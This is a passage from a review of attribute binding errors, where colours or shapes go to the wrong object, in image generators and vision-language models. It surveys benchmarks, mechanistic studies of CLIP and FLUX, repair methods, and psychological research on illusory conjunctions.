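The results are close to the calculated values for up to six elements. For seven or more, they average 13.5 per cent, compared with a calculated 24 per cent. Each row covers only about 50 pictures, but the difference across all four rows is too large to be due to chance.

One weakness of the calculation is that it treats all elements as equally difficult, although the scores for objects and numbers show that they aren't. This doesn't seem to explain the poor results for long prompts. For a prompt with three objects, three attributes, two numbers and two positions, multiplying Gemini's scores for each type also gives about 18 per cent.

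Errors may not be independent either. If they tend to occur in the same pictures, models will get more prompts entirely right than the calculation implies, but if each element becomes harder as the prompt gets longer, models will get fewer long prompts right. Both effects could be present and partly cancel out in the average. The results for long prompts suggest that elements do become harder, but they can't show whether the cause is confusion between attributes, crowded pictures or difficulty with counting.

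### Textures and shapes

Colour may be the easiest attribute to bind. T2I-CompBench++, another widely used test, has separate categories for colour, texture and shape. According to *CoBind* (2026), it scores all three by having a model answer questions about the picture. All six models tested by Shahabadi and colleagues scored lower on shape than on colour or texture. Infinity-8B scored 0.83 for colour, 0.75 for texture and 0.60 for shape, while SDXL scored 0.59, 0.52 and 0.47.

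A model can score low on shape because it fails to produce the shape or because it gives the shape to the wrong object. *SANEval* (2026) helps to separate these problems by reporting scores by the number of objects in the prompt. When there is only one object, the model cannot give its shape to another.

| | One object | Two objects | More than ten objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1, colour | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
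| GPT-Image-1, shape | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, colour | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, shape | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

Shape scores are already low for one object, so the models' main difficulty is drawing unusual shapes at all. Adding a second object lowers the colour scores only slightly. Both scores fall much further in crowded scenes. Attributes may become harder to bind in these scenes, but small or partly hidden objects could also lower the scores. The colour scores are also far below the 91.4 per cent that people gave Gemini for attributes in GenEval 2. The tests use different prompts and scoring, so their scores can't give a single rate of binding errors.

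### What rewriting changes

Many image systems now use a language model to expand the prompt before drawing. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a green bus and a purple microwave. The expanded prompt describes each object in its own sentences, puts the bus on the left and the microwave on the right, and adds that the two don't overlap.

Rewriting the prompts can have a large effect. On GenEval, people accepted 73.1 per cent of FLUX.1-dev's pictures for the original prompts and 95.3 per cent for the rewritten ones. On GenEval 2, rewriting raised FLUX.1-dev's score for whole prompts from 15.3 to 29.5 per cent and Qwen-Image's from 26.8 to 35.8 per cent, but Gemini's only from 31.0 to 32.3 per cent.

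Prompt rewriting can also be tailored to a particular test. *Lens* (2026) includes instructions that explain to the language model how GenEval scores pictures and tell it to follow GenEval's list of required objects, numbers and colours. The resulting score measures the language model and the image model together. It is weaker evidence of how the image model combines concepts, because the rewritten prompt already specifies which colour goes with which object and where to put both.

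### GenOlympiad

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested newer models on 801 prompts chosen to be extremely hard, such as 23 dice that add up to 131 or a compass whose needle points at the setting sun. A picture passes the strict scoring only if it meets every requirement. A vision-language model marks the relevant objects in the picture, and a program counts or measures them. These verdicts agreed with people's on 95.3 per cent of the 365 questions the researchers checked.

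| System | Strict score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by code | 40.5 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, original prompts | 14.9 |

The prompts behind these low scores also test arithmetic, physics, perspective, chemical diagrams and knowledge of the world, so the scores don't show that current models usually misplace attributes. The category closest to binding is probably consistency across a picture, such as keeping a character in the same hat in every panel of a comic. Nano Banana Pro scored 24.4 in that category, but Hu and colleagues don't separate binding errors from other errors.

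GPT-6 Astra is a language model that writes a web page containing a program that draws the picture. Hu and colleagues attribute its lead to reasoning. Code may also make binding easier, because a program sets the colour of each shape explicitly. Astra's pictures scored lower for appearance than those of the best image models.

Rewriting helped GPT-Image-2.5 most on prompts that required calculation, where its score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. This is presumably because the language model worked out the answer in advance. The score for spatial and three-dimensional reasoning fell from 18.4 to 12.5. Another rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1, so the benefit depends on which model does the rewriting.

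### Which binding errors remain?

*MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measures binding errors in a more demanding setting. The model receives separate pictures of two to four people, a background and a long description, and must recreate a real photograph of the group. A program then compares each person in the generated image with everyone in the photograph. It reports a swap when people have exchanged features, and blending when one generated person resembles two or more people in the photograph.

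| Model | Swapped appearance | Blended appearance | Swapped faces | Blended faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 25.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2.5% | 5.4% | 1.5% | 24.4% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 2.5% | 6.6% | 3.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 22.9% | 24.9% | 17.1% | 31.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 18.9% | 23.7% | 18.2% | 26.5% |

The figures are shares of pictures, and appearance includes clothing. The best models rarely swap anything, but they blend faces in about a quarter of the pictures. This suggests that leakage may persist after swaps become rare. The models had pictures of each person to copy from, so the rates may differ for text-only prompts.

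With text prompts, giving an attribute to the wrong object no longer seems to be the most common error. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four systems on 48 difficult descriptions of photographs and sorted the errors into 11 types. Misplaced attributes were one type, but they were not among the most common for any system. Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2 more often drew the wrong number of objects, garbled text or distorted shapes. Language models did all the grading, and the researchers did not check it against human judgements.

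Some current models still make obvious errors with attributes. In one *WeGenBench* (2026) example, GPT-Image-2 gave every object its correct colour and material, while GLM-Image and Z-Image-Turbo either coloured a concrete shoe orange or merged two materials. *DynEval* (2026) reports that models have particular difficulty with attributes when the prompt reverses objects' usual sizes.

Nano Banana Pro also occasionally makes such mistakes. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which the model, prompted for the Pyramids of Giza with a paisley pattern, spread the pattern over the whole picture. A test that only checked whether the pyramids were paisley would have counted this picture as correct.

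## Why do attributes leak inside image models?

If a user asks for "a red apple and a blue cup", "red" can leak to the cup while the text encoder processes the prompt, when image patches take information from the words, or when the patches exchange information with one another.

### What contrastive training rewards

Early versions of Stable Diffusion used the text encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. In contrastive training, it receives a batch of images and captions and has to match each image with its own caption. The loss for image i is:

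lossᵢ = −ln [exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ)]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the vectors of image i and caption j, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls as an image's similarity to its own caption rises relative to its similarity to the other captions.

Contrastive training does little to reward an encoder for binding attributes to objects. Suppose a batch includes an image of a red apple and a blue cup, and the other captions describe a dog on a beach and a city at night. An encoder that only lists the words "red", "apple", "blue" and "cup" can find the right caption. It would need to represent which colour belongs to which object only if the batch also contained the caption "a blue apple and a red cup", and such near misses are rare.

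*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. When a picture showed one object, CLIP chose the right label from five options 92 per cent of the time. When a picture showed two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, and the correct label was "red cube", the other options included the swapped labels "red sphere" and "yellow cube". CLIP's accuracy on these two-object pictures fell to 31 per cent.

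That is above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, but close to the 33 per cent or so expected from a system that detected only which colours and shapes were present. Such a system could usually rule out the two unrelated labels, but would have to choose at random among the other three.

But Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh found in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) that CLIP's vectors do contain information about binding. They trained linear classifiers to read the colour of a given object from a single CLIP vector. On new combinations of colour and shape, the classifiers were right 96 per cent of the time for images and 100 per cent for captions. When CLIP itself had to choose between the correct caption and the swapped one for similar pictures, it was right only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

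The researchers conclude that each encoder stores the pairing, but in a form that doesn't align with the other's. They used swapped captions to train a linear adjustment to the text vectors, and this improved the matching. The result for captions is somewhat weaker than it looks, because even when the researchers trained encoders to detect colours without linking them to objects, the classifiers could still recover the right colour from the text vectors 85 per cent of the time.

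An image generator receives CLIP's text vectors, not its matching score, so CLIP's poor matching doesn't prove that the generator lacks the information it needs to colour the cup.

### Can a generator match colours to objects?

Researchers can give an image generator the same labelling task by using it as a classifier. They add noise to a picture, have the generator predict the noise once for each possible label, and choose the label that gives the smallest average error:

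error(c) = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, c)‖²

Here, ε is the noise they added, xₜ is the noisy picture, and ε̂ is the generator's prediction given label c.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Boulbarss and colleagues, 2025) compared Stable Diffusion used in this way with CLIP and ViLT, a model that processes words and image patches together in one network. The models again chose from five labels, two of them swapped. The table shows accuracy on combinations left out of the further training.

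| Model | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion as a classifier | 39% | 73% |
| ViLT | 29% | 83% |

Before further training, no model did much better than one using only a list of words would. Stable Diffusion also chose an unrelated label 28 per cent of the time, so it had trouble recognising the shapes and colours as well as pairing them. After training, all of its errors on new combinations were swaps. Its score of 73 per cent on these combinations may overstate its ability, because it scored only 52 per cent on combinations it had trained on. Pearson and colleagues suspect that the new combinations included fewer of the colours it confuses, such as yellow and brown.

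ViLT's result suggests that a model can learn binding from a few dozen examples per combination if words and patches interact throughout the network. With the same kind of training, CLIP, whose encoders don't interact before the final comparison, learned the combinations it saw but did worse on new ones.

### What the vector for "cup" contains

Kaplan and colleagues studied the text encoder by generating images from one token at a time. They encoded the whole prompt, kept one token's vector and replaced the others with padding, which carries no content. With the T5 encoder in FLUX.1-schnell, the vector for "dog" from "a green dog" produced no visible trace of green. Among 15,950 pairs of words or expressions from the same prompt, one affected the other in only 11 per cent.

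Encoding each word separately prevents "red" from affecting how the encoder represents "cup", but it also prevents "blue", the correct colour, from doing so. The generator then has to match each colour to the right object.

The direction in which information flows through an encoder also matters. In T5, a token's vector can include information from words before and after it, and Kaplan and colleagues found influence in both directions about equally often. In CLIP, and in Gemma, a language model used as the encoder in some newer systems, the vector can include information only from earlier words. In "a red apple and a blue cup", the vector for "cup" can therefore include "red", but the vector for "apple" can't include "blue". If leakage began in these encoders, it should mostly run from earlier words to later ones. Researchers could test this by reversing the order of the objects.

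CLIP also adds a token at the end of the prompt. Because this token comes last, its vector can draw on both colours and both objects. The cup's patches can take information from it, so they may receive some red even if they take nothing from the word "red" itself. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (2024) makes this point and describes a repair called ToMe, which takes the end vector from a prompt without the attributes, here "an apple and a cup". This removes the mixed colours but doesn't stop the model from confusing the two objects.

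The end vector may matter less in models with other encoders. Kaplan and colleagues found that CLIP concentrates most of a prompt's meaning in one summary token, while T5 and Gemma spread it across the individual words' tokens.

### How attention mixes two colours

In cross-attention, each image patch has a query vector q, and each token has a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight of token j in the patch is:

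wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

The dot product q·kⱼ measures how well the token's key matches the patch's query, and d is the number of dimensions in these vectors. The patch then receives the sum of the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

Here are some invented scores for a patch where the cup is forming, leaving out the other tokens:

| Token | Score, q·k / √d | Weight |
|---|---|---|
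| cup | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| blue | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| red | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| apple | 0.0 | 0.06 |

The patch correctly gives "cup" and "blue" the most weight, but "red" still has more than a third of the weight that goes to colour words. The exponential function never reaches zero, so every token gets some weight. For "red" to have a tenth of the weight of "blue", its score would have to be 2.3 points lower than the score for "blue", instead of 0.5.

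*The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (Polaczek, Kraicer et al., 2026) describes attention as a soft mixing process with no built-in rule of exclusivity. Nothing in the formula requires a patch that attends to "cup" to take its colour from the adjective in front of "cup". The model has to learn this from its training data.

A cup with these weights wouldn't necessarily turn purple, because the values are long vectors that don't have to mix as paints do, and later layers can strengthen one colour and suppress the other. The patches also attend to one another, so red can spread from the apple's patches to the cup's even when the words have the right weights.

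In newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, words and patches share an attention operation, so the words' vectors keep changing as the picture forms. This gives "blue" and "cup" more chances to combine, but it also gives "red" more chances to affect the cup. FLUX also uses one CLIP vector for the whole prompt to adjust the activity of every patch. That vector is the same for every patch, so it doesn't distinguish the cup's patches from the apple's.

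These newer models make fewer binding errors, but neither the new attention nor a language-model encoder eliminates them. *CCG Diffusion* gives an example from Sana, which has both a transformer-based generator and a language-model encoder, Gemma. Given the prompt "a blue banana and a green vase", Sana drew a yellow banana and a blue vase.

### Following red through FLUX

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced leakage in FLUX.1-schnell for the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup". They trained extra networks to imitate parts of the model using units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "red" or a blue region of the picture. They could then calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one.

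A feature that responds to blue regions received most of its input from features for blue, as expected, but features for the word "red" also contributed. Their contributions were between a tenth and a hundredth as large as the main ones.

The researchers amplified these red features to test whether they could change the picture. They used five seeds, the numbers that determine the random noise a picture starts from. The cup turned red for three of the seeds. For the other two, the red features had not contributed to the blue feature, and amplifying them coloured the background instead.

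The researchers then tried 16 prompts with five seeds each. The blue object turned red in 25 per cent of the pictures, but in 62.5 per cent the surroundings turned red instead. Making the amplification more than three times stronger did not turn the object red more often. Only one person labelled these pictures.

The experiment shows that red features can colour the cup when they are greatly amplified. It doesn't show that they cause ordinary leakage, because they are normally weak. A better test would start with pictures in which the cup turned red without intervention and check whether suppressing the same features makes it blue.

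FLUX also represents some pairings correctly. For "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", a feature for "left" contributed to the feature for red regions. When the researchers swapped "left" and "right" in the prompt, a feature for "right" contributed instead. Strengthening the "right" feature and weakening the "left" feature put the red object in the right half of the picture 85 per cent of the time. The same network can therefore contain both correct and incorrect connections, and leakage may depend on their relative strength.

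The prompt matters mainly in the early steps of generating an image. In the first of the model's four steps, the text supplied about 90 per cent of the contributions to the features Mazur and colleagues studied. By the last step, it supplied 5 per cent. Suppressing the features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72 per cent of the pictures, but suppressing them during the last two never removed it. If the cup gets "red" directly from the prompt, it probably does so early.

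Colour can also come from the name of an object. When the prompt asked for a white stop sign, features linked to "stop sign" pushed the colour towards red and often outweighed "white". Across eight prompts for unusually coloured objects, the unmodified model produced the requested colour 36 per cent of the time. Suppressing the main red feature raised this to 56 per cent. Suppressing three associated text features as well raised it to 82 per cent, but made the object unrecognisable in 14 per cent of the pictures. The blue strawberry was unrecognisable every time, possibly because the model relies on red to make a strawberry look like one.

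### Using grammar to guide attention

If attention sends colours to the wrong patches, the grammar of the prompt can help correct this. SynGen, a 2023 method by Rassin and colleagues, parses the prompt to find which adjective modifies which noun. During generation, it adjusts the unfinished picture so that "red" has attention weight in the same patches as "apple" and in different patches from "cup".

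*CCG Diffusion* uses combinatory categorial grammar, in which each word has a category that specifies what it can combine with. "Red" combines with the noun phrase after it, so the parse directly shows that it modifies "apple". The method turns this into logical conditions on the patches, two of which are:

for every patch: red ↔ apple

for every patch: red → not cup

The first means that "red" and "apple" should appear in the same patches, and the second that "red" should not appear where "cup" does. The method treats attention weights as degrees of truth, much as fuzzy set theory treats degrees of membership. If multiplication stands for "and", the patch in the example above violates the second condition to degree 0.17 × 0.47, or about 0.08. The condition is therefore true to degree 0.92, and its loss is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. Before each step, the method slightly changes the unfinished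 picture to reduce the total loss.

With both Stable Diffusion and Sana, *CCG Diffusion* reports the highest attribute-binding scores on T2I-CompBench++ among the methods it compared. The method also rewrites the prompt, so not all of the gain can be credited to attention.

Attend-and-Excite, the earlier method by Chefer and colleagues, strengthens the model's attention to neglected objects. It raised Stable Diffusion 2's score from 50.7 to 64.0 for colour and from 49.2 to 59.6 for texture, but only from 42.2 to 45.2 for shape, according to scores listed in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The small gain for shape fits the evidence that models have trouble drawing unusual shapes even when there is only one object, since moving attention can't help with a shape the model can't draw.

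### Training with swapped captions

Liu and colleagues changed the model instead of correcting each picture. Their method, BiDPO, builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse examples without a separate reward model. The training set contains about 57,000 original images and 95,000 edited ones. Pictures of two objects also come with incorrect captions that swap the objects' attributes or give both objects the same attribute. For "a red ball and a blue cube", the incorrect captions include "a blue ball and a red cube".

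For each picture, the method compares the errors in predicting the noise with the right caption and with a wrong one. Let Δ be the trained model's error minus the error of an unchanged copy. In simplified form, the loss is:

loss = −ln σ(β[Δ(wrong caption) − Δ(right caption)])

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the right caption becomes more useful for predicting the noise and the wrong caption becomes less useful. A diffusion classifier makes the same comparison, but this method uses it for training. The comparison also supplies the near misses that were rare in CLIP's training data. The method gives extra weight to the parts of the picture that the captions describe differently, so the model learns more from the ball and the cube than from the background.

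Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 17 per cent in attribute binding on T2I-CompBench, and 10 per cent across all categories, but they list the benchmark's test set among the sources of their training captions. The model may have improved partly because it was trained on similar prompts, so the gain on unfamiliar prompts could be smaller.

### Do similar objects mix more?

If leakage works like human conceptual combination, Wisniewski's theory implies that it should be more common between similar objects, and Estes and Glucksberg's theory implies that it should be more common for salient attributes. The psychologists did not make either prediction about image models.

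The closest test of the first prediction is in *Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation* by Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024). They wrote 90 prompts that each named two, three or four similar things, such as a duck and a goose, and generated 100 pictures for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 3. An object detector checked whether each picture contained everything named in the prompt, and GPT-4o mini did the same for half of the pictures.

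| Similar objects in the prompt | Original model, detector | Original model, GPT-4o mini | Repaired model, detector | Repaired model, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 53% | 68% | 69% | 91% |
| Three | 38% | 31% | 68% | 84% |
| Four | 33% | 23% | 61% | 69% |

Wei and colleagues report that earlier sets of test prompts were no longer difficult for Stable Diffusion 3, which suggests similar objects are harder for it. But they did not test a matched set of dissimilar pairs. They also counted missing and mixed objects together, so their results don't measure how often attributes leak.

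Their attention maps offer an explanation. Stable Diffusion 3 passes the picture through 24 blocks at each step. For a frog and a bench, the maps for the two words were separate from the fifth block onwards. For a bear and a panda, they were still unclear from the fifth to the eighth block. By the time later blocks had separated them, the wrong information was already in the picture, and the model drew two pandas. In other cases, the maps for "duck" and "goose" had most of their weight in the same place, or the model's CLIP and T5 encoders gave conflicting positions for the cat and the dog.

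The repair pushes the earlier blocks to match the later ones, the two encoders to match each other, and the objects to occupy different places. It also restarts a picture if its objects overlap too much, and rejects it if the second attempt fails. Some of the improvement with three or four objects therefore comes from discarding bad starts.

### Conceptual combination or misrouted information?

If image models mix attributes more between similar objects, that would fit human conceptual combination, but misrouted information could also cause this. A person might notice that a duck and a goose both have beaks and transfer a property from one beak to the other. An image model may mix the birds just because they look alike in the early, blurry stages of generation and compete for the same patches.

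Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing pairs of objects that look alike with pairs that are alike in other ways. An orange resembles a basketball in colour and shape, whereas an apple and a banana look different but have more in common as foods. If visual confusion causes the leakage, attributes should leak more between the orange and the basketball. They should leak more between the apple and the banana if the model aligns concepts as people do, provided that non-visual similarities outweigh visual ones. Wei and colleagues included objects that were similar in meaning or appearance but did not separate the two kinds of similarity.

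No published study seems to have tested whether salient attributes leak more. For "a zebra and a clam", research on people suggests that the clam should get stripes more often than a mane. But stripes cover more of a zebra than its mane does, so they also have more patches to spread from. A fair test would have to vary an attribute's salience without changing how much of the object it covers.

For colours, the existing evidence favours misrouting. In the *DifFRACT* experiment, amplified red features coloured the surroundings more often than the blue object. People combine "apple" with another concept to make sense of a phrase, but a red background would not be a sensible interpretation of any phrase here. The outcome also depended on the seed, which changes the starting noise but not what the model has learned about apples or cups.

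Repairing particular connections supports the same conclusion. Polaczek and colleagues prompted a model that generates video with sound to show a talking parrot on a silent pirate's shoulder. The pirate looked partly like a parrot, and he spoke instead of the parrot. Correcting the connections from the text restored the pirate's appearance, but he still spoke. Correcting the connections between sound and video made the parrot speak, but the pirate still looked partly like a parrot. If the model had formed a single concept of a parrot-like pirate, we would expect the two errors to be harder to fix separately.

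Confusion between word senses is closer to conceptual combination, because it depends on what the model has learned about the words together. Kaplan and colleagues studied 110 prompts for which a model had drawn the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, such as a baseball bat instead of the animal. The word's vector already carried the wrong sense when it left the encoder in 93 per cent of them. Replacing that vector with one from a shorter phrase, such as "bats fly", reduced the error rate from 79 to 20 per cent in FLUX.1-dev and from 94 to 14 per cent in FLUX.1-schnell. The models could draw the right animal, and the error arose when the encoder combined "bats" with "baseball stadium".

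## Do people and language models make binding errors too?

Research on conceptual combination mostly assumes that people bind attributes to the right objects. Someone who reads "red apple" doesn't have to work out whether the red belongs to the apple, and the experiments test how being red affects the apple's other properties. Evidence that people attach attributes to the wrong objects comes from research on visual attention, which studies what people see when a scene contains several objects.

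### Red As and blue Bs

In 1982, the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt reported that people make binding errors when they see a display too briefly. *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres* describes such displays, in which blue As and red Bs flash up with a masking pattern before and after. People quite often report a red A or a blue B. These errors, called illusory conjunctions, also occur when a second task takes up people's attention.

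Some of these reports could be guesses. Suppose letters can be blue, red, green or yellow, and a display contains only blue and red ones. Someone who misses the colour of a blue A and guesses wrongly will say red a third of the time, and green or yellow two thirds of the time. Guessing would therefore produce half as many illusory conjunctions as reports of colours that weren't in the display. If people reported 20 red As and 10 green or yellow ones (invented numbers), guessing would explain five of the red As but not the other 15. In the real experiments, wrong pairings were more common than reports of absent features, so this kind of guessing can't explain them all.

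The correction assumes that people guess each colour equally often. Someone who noticed red in the display, but not where it was, would be more likely to guess red. That would still be a failure of binding, but it might arise when the person answers rather than when they look.

### Feature integration theory

Treisman had predicted illusory conjunctions from her feature integration theory, which she published with Garry Gelade in 1980. In this theory, people first register simple features, such as colours and shapes, across the whole scene at once. They then attend to one location at a time, and attention binds the features there into an object. Without attention, features from different objects can combine.

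The theory also explains how long people take to find things. A red T among black Ts stands out immediately, however many black Ts there are, because its colour is unique. Psychologists call this pop-out. A red T among red Ls and black Ts has no unique feature, so people should have to check the letters one by one. If each check takes t milliseconds and people stop when they find the target, the average time for n letters is:

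target present: t(n + 1)/2

target absent: tn

Each extra letter should therefore add twice as much time when the target is absent as when it is present. In the human data used for comparison in *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026), each extra letter added 9.2 milliseconds when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the ratio is 2.8 rather than two.

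A main objection is that rising search times don't prove that people check items one at a time. A system that examined all the items at once, but had limited capacity to share among them, would also slow down as the display filled up. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions such models as an alternative. Its results suggest that search difficulty varies by degrees and doesn't divide into two kinds.

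They also found that people use colour to narrow the search. In their experiment, 1,250 people looked for a solid yellow square or cube. People found it more easily among yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles than among yellow circles and blue squares alone, although the first display was more varied. In a display of 128 items, including blue circles reduces the number of yellow items from 65 to 43, so anyone who ignores the blue items has fewer left to check. This fits Guided Search, a later theory in which features such as colour steer attention towards likely targets.

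### Models and shared features

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave similar tasks to GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which take a picture and answer in words. All four were perfect at finding a green circle among red circles, even with 50 of them. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were about 90 per cent accurate with five objects, and their accuracy fell substantially as the number rose.

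The models also counted up to about five objects reliably, but did much worse with more. People can reliably judge the number of objects without counting one by one up to about four to six. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between objects with the same features. But swapping the attributes of identical objects would change nothing, so the difficulty with identical objects must be in telling them apart.

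The third task comes closer to illusory conjunctions. The models listed the coloured shapes in a picture, and the researchers varied the number of "feature triplets" it contained. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because the first two share a colour and the last two share a shape. Recombining their features could produce a yellow X. The models made more errors when a scene contained more triplets, and four image generators showed the same pattern when they drew scenes from descriptions. For the models that listed shapes, the researchers counted every change needed to correct the list as an error, so the count also includes objects the model left out or invented.

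In a test with three pairs of shapes, GPT-4V listed every feature correctly 85 per cent of the time when all the pairs were in one picture, and 100 per cent of the time when each pair was in a separate picture. The objects were the same in both cases, so the model could recognise them individually and made its mistakes when it had to deal with them together.

Campbell and colleagues compare the models to people who must answer before they can attend to each object. But they did not test people, and their search and counting prompts asked the models to describe every object before answering. A person following those instructions would have time to attend to each object and would probably succeed where the models failed.

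### Why would a model confuse objects that share features?

Campbell and colleagues argue that binding errors are a side effect of representing objects efficiently. A system with a separate representation for every combination, such as red square or red circle, would need 100,000 representations to cover 100 colours and 1,000 shapes. A system that represents colours and shapes separately needs only 1,100, and can apply what it has learned about red to a shape it has never encountered in red. But if it represents several objects at once, it also has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape.

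On this account, the errors suggest that models build objects from reusable features, which combining concepts also requires. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested this inside Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, by comparing its vectors for coloured letters with two idealised patterns, one for reusable features and one for separate combinations. The similarities between the vectors had a correlation of 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second. When the model searched for a letter, its attention also went mostly to other letters that shared the target's colour or shape.

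*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that Qwen2-VL, an earlier version of the model, uses location to tell objects apart. When the model had to name the one object missing from a caption, it first located that object and then retrieved the colour and shape from that location. The location signal was weaker when many objects shared features. The researchers replaced the weak signal with the average signal for the same location from pictures where fewer objects shared features, which recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

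| Objects in the picture | Little or no sharing of features | Much sharing | Much sharing, location signal replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

This is better evidence about the cause than the error counts are, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the errors became less frequent. It doesn't explain why shared features weaken the location signal.

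### Missing a target or inventing one

Later studies repeated the search tasks with people or newer models. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) found that advanced models showed pop-out for colour and size, but had limits when the target was a combination of features. Zhang and colleagues tested people and three small Google models on the same displays. Across 18 kinds of display, the error rates of people and models correlated at 0.82, so the displays that were hard for people were generally hard for the models too.

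However, a low score on a search task doesn't always mean a model has made binding errors. Someone who combines the red of an L with the shape of a black T should see a red T that isn't there. In Wick's experiment, GPT-4o was right only 50 per cent of the time with 32 letters, but the models hardly ever reported a target that wasn't there. Since half of the displays contained a red T, GPT-4o must have missed nearly all of them. These misses look more like abandoned searches than illusory conjunctions.

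Zhang and colleagues found the expected kind of error. In the largest displays of yellow circles and blue squares, the models reported a yellow square in more than half of the pictures that had none. But when three-dimensional scenes also contained textured yellow cubes, which supplied the same colour and shape, the models almost always answered "absent" and missed up to 79 per cent of the real targets. The researchers think the models fall back on one answer when a scene is too complex. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) also points out that a model can report an absent object without making a binding error.

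The models also didn't use colour the way people did. Adding blue circles to the yellow circles and blue squares made the search easier for people but harder for the models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model answering in one pass can't first set aside everything blue and then look again at what is left.

### One object at a time

If binding fails because a system processes too many objects at once, going through them one by one should help. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this by training one version of Qwen2.5-VL to answer directly and another to first give the coordinates, colour and shape of each object in turn. Both learned to find a single target among 49 other letters, but only the second still did well when the picture contained more targets. More targets should make the task easier, so the first version had probably learned a shortcut that fitted the training pictures.

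The two versions differed in the same way at counting. After training on pictures of up to ten objects, the version that pointed could also count 11 to 15 objects, while the other version's accuracy fell to zero for larger numbers.

After the pointing training, Qwen2.5-VL also attended much more to the target and much less to the other letters. In Molmo, which its developers had already trained to point, attention moved from object to object as the model wrote the coordinates. Replacing the attention for one object with the attention for another could make Molmo write the second object's coordinates. This may explain why asking Campbell's models to describe each object was not enough, since a model can write a list without attending to each item properly.

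Current models need less help. Wick found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98 per cent of the time with 32 letters. GPT-5.5 wrote more reasoning tokens when there were more letters, much as people take longer. But each extra letter added about five tokens when the target was present and three when it was absent, whereas people take longer when the target is absent. Wick suggests that the model may be using the tokens to justify a target it has already found, rather than to check every letter. Claude Opus 4.8 did just as well while typically writing only about five tokens per picture, so the number of tokens doesn't reliably show how a model searches.

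These results cover simple letters and shapes. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes vision models as much worse than the brain at binding, especially in cluttered scenes where objects share features.

### How a language model links Bob to Bangkok

Text also requires binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. To answer, a model has to combine a fact from its training, that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, with a fact found only in the passage, that Bob lives in Thailand's capital.

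The researchers found that the model adds a kind of tag to each person and each country, with matching tags for those that belong together:

vector for "Bob" = f(Bob) + b(2)

vector for "Thailand" = g(Thailand) + c(2)

Here f(Bob) and g(Thailand) represent the person and the country, and b(2) and c(2) are the matching tags for the second pair. When asked about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag matches his. If this is right, swapping the tags on the two countries should make the model place Bob in Paris, even though the text still places him in Thailand. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B's answers matched the text.

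| Change to the model's vectors | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

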